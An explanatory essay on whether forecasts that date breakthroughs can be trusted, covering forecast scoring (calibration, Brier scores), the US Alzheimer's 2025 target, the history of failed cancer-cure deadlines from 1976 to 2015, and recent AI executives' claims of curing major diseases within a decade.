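# Can forecasts of when breakthroughs will arrive be trusted before the problem is understood?

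## What does it mean to date a breakthrough that nobody knows how to make?

A dated forecast of a breakthrough is a claim that a long-sought discovery or invention will arrive by or around a given year. Scientists, officials, company heads and journalists have put dates on a cure for cancer, electricity from nuclear fusion and artificial intelligence that matches human beings, each time before anyone knew how to achieve it. A breakthrough here means an advance that removes the core obstacle to such a goal, which is the unsolved part of the problem that keeps the goal out of reach.

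Predicting technology became an organised activity after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern field to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 study for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, created in the late 1940s to assist the Air Force, developed the Delphi survey, which polls experts over several rounds and shows them an anonymous summary of the group's earlier answers before they reply again. In a 1964 RAND survey, researchers asked participants to name breakthroughs that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The Council's definition of technology forecasting covers the invention of a device, its timing, its performance and how fast it spreads. These are very different tasks, because a forecaster has sales figures for predicting how fast an existing machine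 will spread but not for predicting when an unknown machine will exist.

### Forecasts and targets

Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, in OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, define forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information. They define goals as what people would like to happen, and say organisations too often set them without forecasting whether they are realistic. People set targets, which are goals with dates, to direct effort or win support, and may not expect to meet them.

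The American plan for Alzheimer's disease shows how easily the two are confused. In January 2012 the Obama administration circulated a draft goal of effective treatment and prevention by 2025. Neergaard (2012), in *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025*, reported that the draft gave no details of how to fund the research needed to meet the deadline. The US Department of Health and Human Services concedes in its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) that the disease is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable", and points to two approved drugs that act on amyloid, a protein that marks the disease in the brain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes these drugs more modestly, as aimed at slowing the early stage. Officials and outside groups told the auditors for GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*, published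 in June 2026, that progress towards a cure "is not predictable".

It is hard to call 2025 a failed forecast, because nobody had attached a probability to it. An official who privately put the chance at five percent could have signed the plan in good conscience, since a target can be ambitious. But patients and families who hear "by 2025" will reasonably take it as what the government expects.

GAO also wants HHS to adopt near-term goals, each with a measure, a quantity and a date. Its two examples are the number of nursing assistants with a certificate in dementia care and the number of tested support methods for carers. Agencies know how to produce both, so a target for goals like these is close to a forecast of what they will achieve with enough money and staff. But money spent on a cure pays for attempts, which may fail.

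### One date or a spread of dates

Even an honest forecast can be hard to interpret if it gives only a single year. "2045" might be the year by which the forecaster thinks success is as likely as not, the single most likely year, or the earliest year the forecaster can imagine. Giving probabilities for several dates removes the ambiguity. Suppose someone gives a breakthrough a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 75 percent by 2080, leaving 25 percent for later or never. A newspaper that printed only "2045" would leave out the one-in-four chance that the breakthrough still hasn't arrived by 2080. Another forecaster who also says 2045 might put nearly all the probability between 2040 and 2050, and so consider a later arrival very unlikely.

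Old forecasts rarely included numerical probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasting exercises for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that most forecasters gave little or no indication of their confidence, or used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities. Without numbers, a forecaster's record is nearly impossible to judge, because getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90 percent.

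### How to score a dated forecast

To score a forecast, people must first agree on what counts as the event. Open Philanthropy's review gives examples of both precise and vague old forecasts. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked by measurement alone. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 could refer to one universal vaccine or to wide delivery of several ordinary ones. Vagueness is a bigger problem for breakthroughs than for most subjects, because people have to describe something that does not exist yet. The Alzheimer's target is also ambiguous. HHS's 2025 update lists the goal as "prevent and effectively treat", but a page later gives it as prevent *or* effectively treat. A judge who accepted "or", and who counted a drug that slows decline as effective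 treatment, might call the target met.

When a forecasting question can't be worded precisely, it can name judges to decide the outcome. On Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts, a question asked whether two groups of developers would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that their "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices gave out substantial excess heat. Nobody could define "convincing" exactly, so the question named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Forecasters therefore had to predict how the judges would decide as well as whether the devices worked.

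Forecasts that are not yet due need to be handled separately, because a claim that something will happen within fifty years can come true tomorrow but cannot fail for fifty years. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows how this skews the results when a collection of forecasts is checked partway through. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each. At every check before the last due date, the forecaster appeared to have set the probabilities too low, because a forecast not yet due could be counted only if its event had already happened. The same effect appeared in 2,018 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. Only 35 had due dates still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

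The remedy is to leave out every forecast whose due date lies ahead, even those that have already come true. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that an evaluator can score the years that have passed and leave the rest, which is another reason to want a spread of probabilities.

Once the due dates have passed and the outcomes are known, an evaluator can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when they had put it below 20 percent. They could tell wet days from dry ones,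 but their probabilities of 80 percent or more were much too high.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster good, since someone who always repeats the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and tell nobody anything. The Brier score, which comes from the same article, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. In its common modern form, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, squares the result, and averages over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version counts the "yes" and the "no" separately and so runs from 0 to 2.)

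Suppose four hypothetical breakthroughs have the same due date, and only one, A, arrives by then. One forecaster gives them varying probabilities, another gives each 25 percent, and a third gives only 0 or 100 percent.

| Breakthrough | Arrived? | Graded: probability (squared error) | Always 25% (squared error) | Certain: probability (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 80% (0.04) | 25% (0.5625) | 100% (0) |
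| B | no | 60% (0.36) | 25% (0.0625) | 100% (1) |
| C | no | 30% (0.09) | 25% (0.0625) | 0% (0) |
| D | no | 10% (0.01) | 25% (0.0625) | 0% (0) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.125** | **0.1875** | **0.25** |

The forecaster who used only zeros and ones got three out of four right but still ranks last, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. Brier remarked that a forecaster who does this without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself".

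The middle forecaster in the table used a base rate, which is how often the event happened in a set of past cases called the reference class. A base rate provides a standard for judging a forecast. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as the long-run average. Weather services can calculate that average from decades of records. For a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the reference class could be all the drugs that have entered trials for it, all chronic brain diseases, or all government health goals with a target date. Each would give a different base rate, and statistics has no rule for choosing the right one.

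### Four levels of understanding

Predicting when a solution will arrive seems more justified for some problems than for others. Hyndman's *What Can Be Forecast?* ties an event's predictability to how well people understand the factors behind it and how much unexplained variation remains. A rough scale applies this idea to breakthroughs. "Cause" on this scale means the mechanism a solution would have to act on.

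1. Researchers know the cause and have a working method, and only scaling up remains. Example: vaccinating the rest of a population against measles.
2. Researchers know the cause but have no method that works at the needed scale. Example: fusion power, where physicists understand the reaction but nobody has a power station that runs on it.
3. Researchers do not know the cause. Example: Alzheimer's disease, whose causes, by HHS's account, scientists are still learning.
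4. Nobody knows whether the goal is possible at all. Example: useful heat from the "low-energy nuclear reactions" in the Metaculus question.

This is a working scale, not an established classification, but it resembles some earlier ideas. In 1971 the physician Lewis Thomas wrote of "halfway technology", treatments such as organ transplants that, according to *Remembering Lewis Thomas* in Issues in Science and Technology, doctors must keep using until someone understands the disease. In *Nature* in 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for when research can be expected to solve a social problem. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the technology must embody the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge its results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research must improve a standard technical core that already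 exists. Vaccines meet all three rules, while the teaching of reading, after a century of competing methods, does not. When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz thinks nobody should advertise research on it as likely to succeed in the short or medium term.

Vaccines also fit the scale awkwardly. Sarewitz and Nelson note that the first one came more than two centuries ago from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, not from basic research. People had a working method while the cause was still unknown, so a problem can jump from level 3 to level 1, skipping level 2. A forecaster who waited for the explanation would have missed the vaccine.

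A harder difficulty is that someone has to judge where a problem belongs on the scale before it is solved. A researcher who believes that amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease would put it at level 2 and call the present drugs a weak first method. One who goes by HHS's list of contributing factors, which includes genes, education, diabetes and head injury, would put it at level 3. The judgement looks easier in hindsight, because once a problem is solved everyone can see what the core obstacle was, and can easily conclude that the problem had been well understood all along. A historian who rates old problems this way will find that the scale predicts very well, but this is no evidence that it works, because the ratings relied on knowing the outcome.

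### Meaning, accuracy and use

Whether anyone can trust such a date is really three questions, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One question is whether the speaker has any grounds for choosing that year over one twenty years later. A track record cannot fully settle this, because some correct forecasts are lucky guesses. We also need to consider whether anyone can foresee a discovery without already having made it, and what someone who has no idea of the solution can learn from past cases.

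The historical record can show whether such dates have been accurate. The evidence has to be whole collections of old forecasts that are precise enough to judge and whose predicted dates have passed, preferably with a base rate for comparison.

A forecast can also be judged by its usefulness. The National Research Council holds that accuracy, though desirable, is not strictly necessary, and that a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This standard is fair for planning but very lenient for judging forecasters, because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made otherwise. Funding for dementia research at the US National Institutes of Health rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to GAO. The 2025 deadline may have helped, but Congress had passed a law on the disease before the deadline existed,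 and the funding totals don't isolate the deadline's effect from other causes.

Meteorologists have drawn a similar distinction for decades. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps someone decide). A forecast can easily be high in quality but low in value, or the reverse. CAWCR's guide gives the examples of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but nearly useless, and a forecast of thunderstorms in slightly the wrong places, which scores badly but may still help the person who has to warn the public. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a forecast is meaningful, though, because a forecaster can sincerely report a belief that has no basis.

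### Why famous examples prove little

Most arguments on the subject rely on anecdotes. Open Philanthropy's review found that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Skeptics often cite the broken promises to cure cancer. People remember such cases because they are striking, and then judge how common they are by how easily they come to mind.

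Selecting forecasts by their outcomes distorts a forecaster's record even when everyone remembers the forecasts accurately. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred breakthroughs a 10 percent chance of arriving by its due date is perfectly calibrated if ten arrive. But a writer who collects only those ten will see a pessimist who called every one of them unlikely, and a writer who collects only the other ninety will see someone who was right every time but oddly reluctant to rule anything out. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes a closely related error, in which analysts group forecasts by how long the events took to arrive and so make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated within each group.

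*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that people who know they will be judged only when something extreme happens have a reason to exaggerate its probability. Someone who predicts a revolution every year will be quoted when one comes. The article recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, not by how things turned out, and then counting the outcomes in each group. For breakthroughs, that means also finding the dull predictions that nobody quoted when their dates passed.

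## Why have dated promises to cure cancer failed?

People have been promising to cure cancer by particular dates for more than half a century, and most of those dates have passed. Hopes of a cure are older. In the 1930s, cigarette packets came with cards about new technology, and one card explained how high-voltage X-rays could help to win the "War on Cancer", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Future's War on Cancer* (2011). In 1956 the health reporter Victor Cohn thought that surgeons might find an answer by removing glands. At the end of the 1960s, campaigners proposed a deadline and asked the American government to pay for meeting it.

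### The campaign for 1976

In 1968 Solomon Garb, the scientific director of a medical centre in Denver, published *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. Garb argued that researchers already had good leads, and that the country should exploit them by making the cure a national goal, as it had with putting a man into orbit. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the campaign based on more than sixty interviews, Garb took several lessons from the space programme: money could buy scientific talent, an agency that reported directly to the president had great advantages over one buried in a department, and a clearly defined goal helped enormously. These lessons are all about organising research, and would be enough only if the scientific side of the problem was nearly settled.

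Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied Congress for medical research for years, read the book and gave copies to her friends. Her conversations with Garb, the lobbyist Luke Quinn, the Boston physician Sidney Farber and others led to the creation of a Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer. On 9 December 1969 the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". Quinn wrote the text, which quoted Farber's belief that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the only things missing were the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. Quinn proposed the date as a question: "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

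The advertisement gave 1976 as a target, but its forecast, Farber's "so close", had no date. Most readers would have taken the two together to mean that a cure was about seven years away.

Farber had grounds for optimism. In the late 1940s he gave children with acute leukaemia a drug called aminopterin and produced the first remissions, though they were short. By the late 1960s other doctors were combining several drugs and curing some children with the disease. This showed that drugs could cure a cancer that had spread through the body. It gave little reason to think they could cure tumours of the lung, colon or breast, which killed far more people and responded much less well to the same kind of treatment.

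### Who promised a cure by the Bicentennial?

Rettig traces the promise of a cure by 1976 to campaigners and Congress, though popular accounts often attribute it to President Nixon. In March 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas introduced a resolution to create a panel of consultants to recommend what was needed to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. That month Representative John Rooney, at Quinn's request, introduced another that called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Both houses adopted Rooney's resolution that summer, slightly amended and without a dissenting vote. Everyone could benefit from the resolution without having to take responsibility for it. Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the American Cancer Society called it preposterous, and that the scientists were silent too.

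Nixon took up the cause later. In January 1971 he called for the kind of concentrated effort that had "split the atom and took man to the moon", and asked for another $100 million. When he signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, he described a "national commitment for the conquest of cancer" and hoped that people would look back on it "in the years ahead" as his administration's most significant act. Neither passage contains a date. Cancer History Project's *A document in perspective* attributes the Bicentennial promise to the most optimistic of the act's boosters. So the campaigners set the date, and the legislators who unanimously endorsed it share more of the blame than Nixon does.

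Yarborough also remembered an older prediction that looks more like a real forecast. Cancer experts had once assured him that a billion dollars a year would lead to an understanding of cancer's cause and cure within a decade. NCI's budget reached about a billion dollars around 1980, though inflation had made that sum worth much less than when the experts made their prediction. No general cure had followed by 1990. A defender could still say that the money came too late and bought too little, and every forecast that depends on funding has the weakness that it can be defended this way.

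Lasker and her allies chose a panel of consultants that was half doctors and scientists and half laypeople. The laypeople included the head of an advertising agency, the managing editor of a New York newspaper, and Republican businessmen who could neutralise opposition from the White House. By Rettig's account, the organisers included enough veterans of earlier campaigns to guarantee the outcome. They were not trying to find out what scientists expected, so the panel was almost the opposite of a Delphi survey, in which the organisers want to learn how far the experts differ. But the panel's report was more careful than the advertisement. In it, the panel admitted that the nature of cancer was not fully understood, and based its case on the promising areas that a decade of basic research had opened up.

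The Senate passed its version of the act by 79 votes to 1, and the House passed its own by 350 to 5. The act greatly enlarged the national cancer programme. The National Institutes of Health, NCI's parent body, opposed it, as did most biomedical scientists, who according to Rettig were acutely aware of how long and uncertain the path from research to treatment was. The experts closest to the work were therefore less confident than the public campaign suggested, though few of them had objected to the date.

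### What planners thought the obstacle was

NCI was enthusiastic partly because scientists had established that viruses cause certain leukaemias in chickens, mice and rats. In 1964 the institute began a $10 million programme to find out whether they also do so in people, and four years later it merged this with work on solid tumours to form the Special Virus Cancer Program. If a virus caused human leukaemia, researchers could hope to make a vaccine, as they had for polio. On the scale from the previous section, finding the virus would have moved cancer from level 3 (cause unknown) to level 2 (cause known, but no working method), with vaccination as a promising method to try.

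Other programmes tested large numbers of chemicals, either to identify those that cause cancer or to find drugs that kill tumours. In the 1971 financial year NCI spent $31.2 million on contracts for virus research, $23.8 million on drug research and $9.7 million on research into cancer-causing chemicals.

To manage all this, Carl Baker, who later became NCI's director, and the industrial sociologist Louis Carrese developed the convergence technique. They adapted it from methods engineers used to schedule and cost the production of large systems. Planners first wrote down the programme's objectives in detail, then compared approaches, chose which to prioritise, worked out how the parts depended on one another, and picked specific research projects. Finally, they drew the plan as a chart showing the staff, equipment and money each part would need. In 1964 Baker, Carrese and the virologist Frank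 Rauscher produced such a plan for leukaemia in three weeks, and NCI's advisory council enthusiastically endorsed it as a way of making "speedy progress".

The people with the most detailed plan for solving cancer adapted their technique from engineering, but left out firm estimates of how long each step would take. Rettig explains that research was too uncertain for such estimates. A few years later, a lobbyist set a date for curing cancer.

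Two well-known biologists objected to the crash programme for different reasons. Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University said that an all-out effort against cancer would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Apollo's engineers could calculate a spacecraft's path before they built it, whereas cancer researchers had no way to calculate which molecule would stop a tumour. (A later section discusses whether crash programmes always need settled science.) James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned that money for "relevant" research would pay for a great deal of well-meant but mediocre work, in which case a deadline might even slow discovery down.

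Doubting a predicted date is much easier than knowing where the breakthrough will come from, as Spiegelman's later career shows. In the 1970s he became a leading figure in the search for human tumour viruses, with support from the virus programme, and reported traces of them in several common cancers. Other laboratories could not confirm that these viruses caused the disease. He had been right that the basic science was missing, but he then misjudged which piece.

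### Genes, and many diseases

The Bicentennial year brought an unplanned breakthrough in understanding cancer. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt reported that normal birds, including uninfected chickens, carry a close relative of the cancer-causing gene in a virus that gives chickens tumours. The virus had evidently picked up the gene from a bird's cell. Cells therefore contain genes of their own that can drive a tumour without any virus. These genes are now called oncogenes when they are altered or overactive. In the early 1980s several teams traced a human bladder cancer to a single-letter change in one such gene. Others soon identified tumour suppressors, genes that normally restrain growth and whose loss helps a cancer to develop.

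Curing cancer turned out to involve hundreds of separate goals, which made a single cure very unlikely. Tumours in different organs, and in different patients with the same diagnosis, carry different combinations of damaged genes. The cells within one tumour also differ, so a drug that kills nearly all of them may leave a few resistant cells from which the tumour grows back.

The virus theory was partly right. Viruses cause a minority of human cancers, including nearly all cervical cancers, and a vaccine against the virus responsible for those has been on sale since 2006. Research funded by the Special Virus Cancer Program also gave biologists tools for studying genes and, later, HIV. But the planners' expectation that viruses would explain cancer in general proved wrong, and without it they had no reason to think that seven years, or any other period, would be enough.

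Finding a cause did not lead quickly to a treatment, even for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a fairly uncommon cancer with an unusually simple cause. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients with the disease. In the 1980s biologists worked out that the abnormality fuses two genes into one that drives the cancer. Doctors first gave patients imatinib, a drug that blocks the product of this fused gene, in 1998, 38 years after the first clue. It worked so well that American regulators approved it in 2001, after only three years of human trials.

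Metastatic testicular cancer did become curable around the time of the Bicentennial. From 1974 Lawrence Einhorn in Indiana treated men who had it with a combination of drugs that included cisplatin, and most of them recovered. Barnett Rosenberg had discovered cisplatin's effect by accident in the 1960s, while using platinum electrodes to pass an electric current through a culture of bacteria. The 1969 advertisement could not have cited cisplatin as a reason for hope, because no one had yet given it to a patient.

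By January 1975, with a year to go, the public goal had changed. In a progress report, Rauscher, by then NCI's director, gave the goal as reducing cancer cases, illness and deaths. The report described real advances. In one trial, doctors gave a drug called L-PAM to women whose breast cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Among those who had not gone through menopause, the cancer came back within two years in 1 of 30 who took the drug and 11 of 37 who took a placebo. But Otis Brawley, the oncologist who comments on the report for Cancer History Project, points out that it relies on substitutes for the number of deaths, such as earlier detection and higher five-year survival.

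Brawley also describes harm from moving too fast. A breast-screening project that began in 1972 enrolled more than 270,000 women before radiologists had enough training in reading the images, or pathologists in reading the biopsies. A specialist later reviewed 506 very small growths from the project and found that 66 were not cancer, even in its earliest form. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually by removing the breast and the chest muscles. It would be unfair to blame the 1976 deadline for this, since doctors also adopt tests too early when there is no deadline. Still, Brawley says that reports like Rauscher's were a common way of keeping up momentum and public support, and a programme that needs to keep these up has little reason to wait.

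### Suffering and death by 2015

NCI itself set the next famous date. On 11 February 2003 its director, the cancer surgeon Andrew von Eschenbach, told the institute's advisory board that he had set a "challenge goal". The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) gives the goal as "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The term "challenge goal" suggests a target, but he defended it as a forecast when board members questioned him in June. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) quotes his answer: "We do not believe that it's an unrealistic expectation".

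Von Eschenbach had better evidence than Garb. Biologists had just finished sequencing the human genome, and imatinib had shown that a drug aimed at one damaged gene could work extremely well. According to The Cancer Letter's later summary of his speeches, he argued that an "exponential" rate of progress would make his 2015 goal possible. His argument was weak because nobody had shown how much a given increase in knowledge would reduce deaths. The number of known cancer genes or published papers can double every few years while the death rate falls by one or two percent a year.

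He also tried to narrow the goal. During a visit to the UC Davis Cancer Center he said he did not mean to "cure" or eliminate all cancer, and he later said he had been thinking of control, so a patient who lives for decades with a suppressed tumour would count as a success. But the goal was to eliminate deaths. That requires controlling every kind of cancer in practically every patient, including those diagnosed late, which is hardly easier than curing most of them.

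In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the National Cancer Institute's goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2010, five years early. In its reply, which its director shared publicly in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, the institute said this would cost $4.2 billion on top of a yearly budget of nearly $5 billion. A technology initiative would get $2.5 billion, and the rest would pay for five years of better trial networks and for raising the number of cancer centres from 60 to 75. An agency knows how to buy these things, but the institute was much vaguer about what they would achieve. It conceded that the goal "may not be fully achievable by 2010", but said the gap would narrow.

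The letter put the share of patients who could expect to survive at 65 percent and discussed what would follow from raising it to 90 percent by 2010. Twenty-one years after the letter, the figure is 70 percent. The letter also expressed hope that better imaging and detection could raise the survival rate for ovarian cancer to 85 percent, but today about half of patients live five years. In 2015, nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer.

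In a 2016 interview with the news site MedPage Today, reprinted as *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), von Eschenbach explained why the statement was the biggest mistake of his life. He mainly regretted how he had presented it. "I did not have the wrong idea", he said, but people had not understood what he meant. Harold Varmus, his successor but one, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the 1976 work on oncogenes, was harsher. According to Big Think, Varmus said the claim was not based on reality.

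The interview does contain a serious argument for the goal. The biologist David Baltimore had told von Eschenbach that the goal was dangerous and irresponsible, given how complex cancer is. Von Eschenbach answered with a story about people on an island who have never seen anything fly but birds. If they were shown a jumbo jet, they would take forever to explain how it finds Paris. But he was asking them only to stop it from landing there, which he said his five-year-old grandson could do with a few tools. By his own account, Baltimore half agreed and said that perhaps scientists spent too much time on what they did not know.

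This argument is partly right. Doctors have often found treatments before they understood why they worked, as Einhorn's success with cisplatin shows. But while anyone can wreck a plane, a cancer treatment has to stop the tumour and leave the patient alive, which is hard because cancer cells are the patient's own cells with a few changes. The argument also provides no basis for predicting a date, since a treatment that can come without an explanation might come next year or in fifty years.

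Watson was at the same meeting, and said he would spend a billion dollars on cutting off tumours' blood supply. In 1998 a reporter had quoted him as saying that drugs that do this would cure cancer in two years. Watson disputed the quotation, and remembered saying only that trials would soon show whether the drugs worked. Several have since reached the market, where they typically delay a tumour's growth by some months. If the quotation is right, even Watson, who had warned against the crash programme of 1971, predicted a cure within two years on the basis of promising results in mice.

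### Ten more years

Also in 2015, Gary Gilliland, the new head of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, said it was plausible that within ten years there would be curative treatments for most, if not all, human cancers. At the time, treatments that turn the immune system against tumours had begun to produce lasting remissions in patients whom nothing else had helped. Immune therapies have since become standard for several cancers, including melanoma and some leukaemias and lymphomas. But the ten years ended in 2025 without curative treatments for most cancers that have spread. Only about 13 percent of patients with pancreatic cancer live five years after diagnosis. The prediction failed as worded, although it is debatable how much Gilliland claimed by calling it "plausible".

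President Obama announced a Cancer Moonshot in January 2016 and put Vice President Biden in charge. Obama spoke of making America the country that cures cancer "once and for all", but gave no year. The working target was to make ten years' worth of progress in five. Nobody can tell whether it was met, because there is no agreed unit of progress and no way to observe how much would have happened without the programme.

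Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in February 2022 with a measurable target of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. That requires an average fall of about 2.7 percent a year. The fall since 1991 has averaged about 1.3 percent, so the pace would have to double and stay there until 2047. The country missed a similar target before. In the 1990s the American Cancer Society challenged it to halve its cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015, and the Society later counted a fall of 26 percent, about half its goal.

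Planners can learn more from these numerical targets than from promises of a cure, because they can use the size of the shortfall in 2015 when setting the next goal.

### What happened to the death rate

In *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society puts five-year survival for all cancers together at 70 percent, compared with about half in the mid-1970s. The age-adjusted death rate has fallen by 34 percent since its peak in 1991. The Society also projects about 626,000 American deaths from cancer in 2026, nearly double the 318,000 that the 1969 advertisement gave for the previous year. The number of deaths has risen despite the lower death rate because the population has grown and aged.

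The death rate is the most informative of these measures, because five-year survival can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a woman will die of a tumour at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find it when she is 67, she counts as a death within five years, but if a scan finds it when she is 64, she counts as a survivor. Some of the rise in five-year survival since the 1970s comes from earlier diagnosis of this kind, and some from better treatment.

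The cancer death rate rose for twenty years after the National Cancer Act of 1971, largely because of smoking in earlier decades. Much of the later fall came from people giving up cigarettes, and the rest from earlier detection and better treatment. So the most effective measure against cancer deaths needed no breakthrough, and doctors had good evidence for it before 1971. Cigarette sales would have given a forecaster in 1971 a better basis for predicting cancer deaths than the search for a cure.

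A fall of a third is still a very large gain, though sceptics who cite the missed dates sometimes write as if the research had produced nothing. In a 1973 book about the world of 1994, the former NCI scientist Michael Shimkin wrote that truly useful drugs were "still in the future" but that there was every reason to expect them. He added that cancer research could advance only as fast as the sciences it depends on. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the passage as less hopeful than the predictions of the 1950s. Shimkin's forecast has held up far better than the advertisement, mostly because he named no year for the drugs.

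### AI and "less than a decade"

The newest dates come from people who build artificial intelligence. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went further in a video for investors before the company's stock-market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", which means before the end of 2036.

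As in 1969, someone who wanted money named a date in public. But the sales setting cannot fully explain the claim, because Amodei had set out much the same view in an essay two years earlier. The essay was more careful. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that it made the timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI and described different goals for the four diseases. For cancer, Amodei thought a reduction of 95 percent or more in cases and deaths seemed possible. Anthropic's founders are also more cautious in their letter to investors, which describes AI as "potentially" curing these diseases. In the video, the only condition is "if we do this right".

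The case for the date rests on the speed of discovery. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei argued in an earlier interview that AI working with the best scientists could make medical progress ten times faster, fitting a century of advances into five or ten years. There is some evidence that AI can make discoveries as well as speed up routine work. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. AI could also address the problem that defeated the planners of 1971. If cancer is hundreds of diseases, the best human researchers have to be divided among them, whereas a company can run as many copies of a good AI researcher as its computers allow.

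The replies were quick and mostly hostile. Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, collected other replies, several from people who expect a lot from AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, also said "impossible". Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, said only "not likely", because biology is still largely unmapped and proof from randomised trials in people takes the most time.

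The first of these reasons is missing data. One drug developer in Marcus's collection estimated that data exist for less than one percent of biology. An AI system can reason very well about published results and still be unable to determine what a molecule does inside a human tumour if nobody has measured it. How serious this is depends on how quickly AI-directed laboratories can make the missing measurements, which nobody knows yet.

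Another commenter put numbers on the argument about trials, calculating that the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken a median of 10 years, and a mean of 14, from the first human dose to American approval. A drug that entered trials on the day of Amodei's video would therefore have about an even chance of missing the deadline, even if it was eventually approved. More than nine in ten cancer drugs that enter human trials never are. AI can already remove some delays, and Anthropic's founders say that their models cut the writing of a trial report "from months to minutes". But most of a cancer trial is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see whether they live longer, which faster writing doesn't shorten.

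Amodei's essay also has a good reply to this. Trials take so long largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the old treatment, so doctors need many patients and years to see the difference. A drug with a dramatic effect shows it quickly, as imatinib did in three years. The median of the last 20 approvals is therefore the right reference class if AI finds ordinary drugs faster, but not if it finds many drugs as good as imatinib. The disagreement is then more about whether such a drug exists for most cancers than about regulators. Resistance in tumours with many damaged genes is a strong reason to doubt it, though combinations of drugs have overcome resistance in some cancers.

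A tenfold speed-up might also be too little. Suppose the cancer death rate would have kept falling for another hundred years at its average pace since 1991, and AI compresses that century of progress into ten years. The rate would then be about 73 percent lower than today, and with the present population, some 170,000 Americans a year would still die of cancer. The calculation is crude, since a breakthrough, with or without AI, could make the rate fall faster than the trend. But it shows that the promise also depends on the assumption that a century of research at the ordinary pace would have ended cancer.

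One of the critics, an oncology executive, thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. This is close to what von Eschenbach said he had meant in 2003. The Argument, a magazine, asks whether curing cancer would mean that it can never return, or that five years later survivors can expect to live as long as everyone else. Amodei's phrase could mean any of these. If most cancers are under control in 2036 but several hundred thousand people still die of cancer each year, both sides will be able to say they were right, unless they agree on a measure beforehand. They could use the death rate, with Amodei's own figure of 95 percent.

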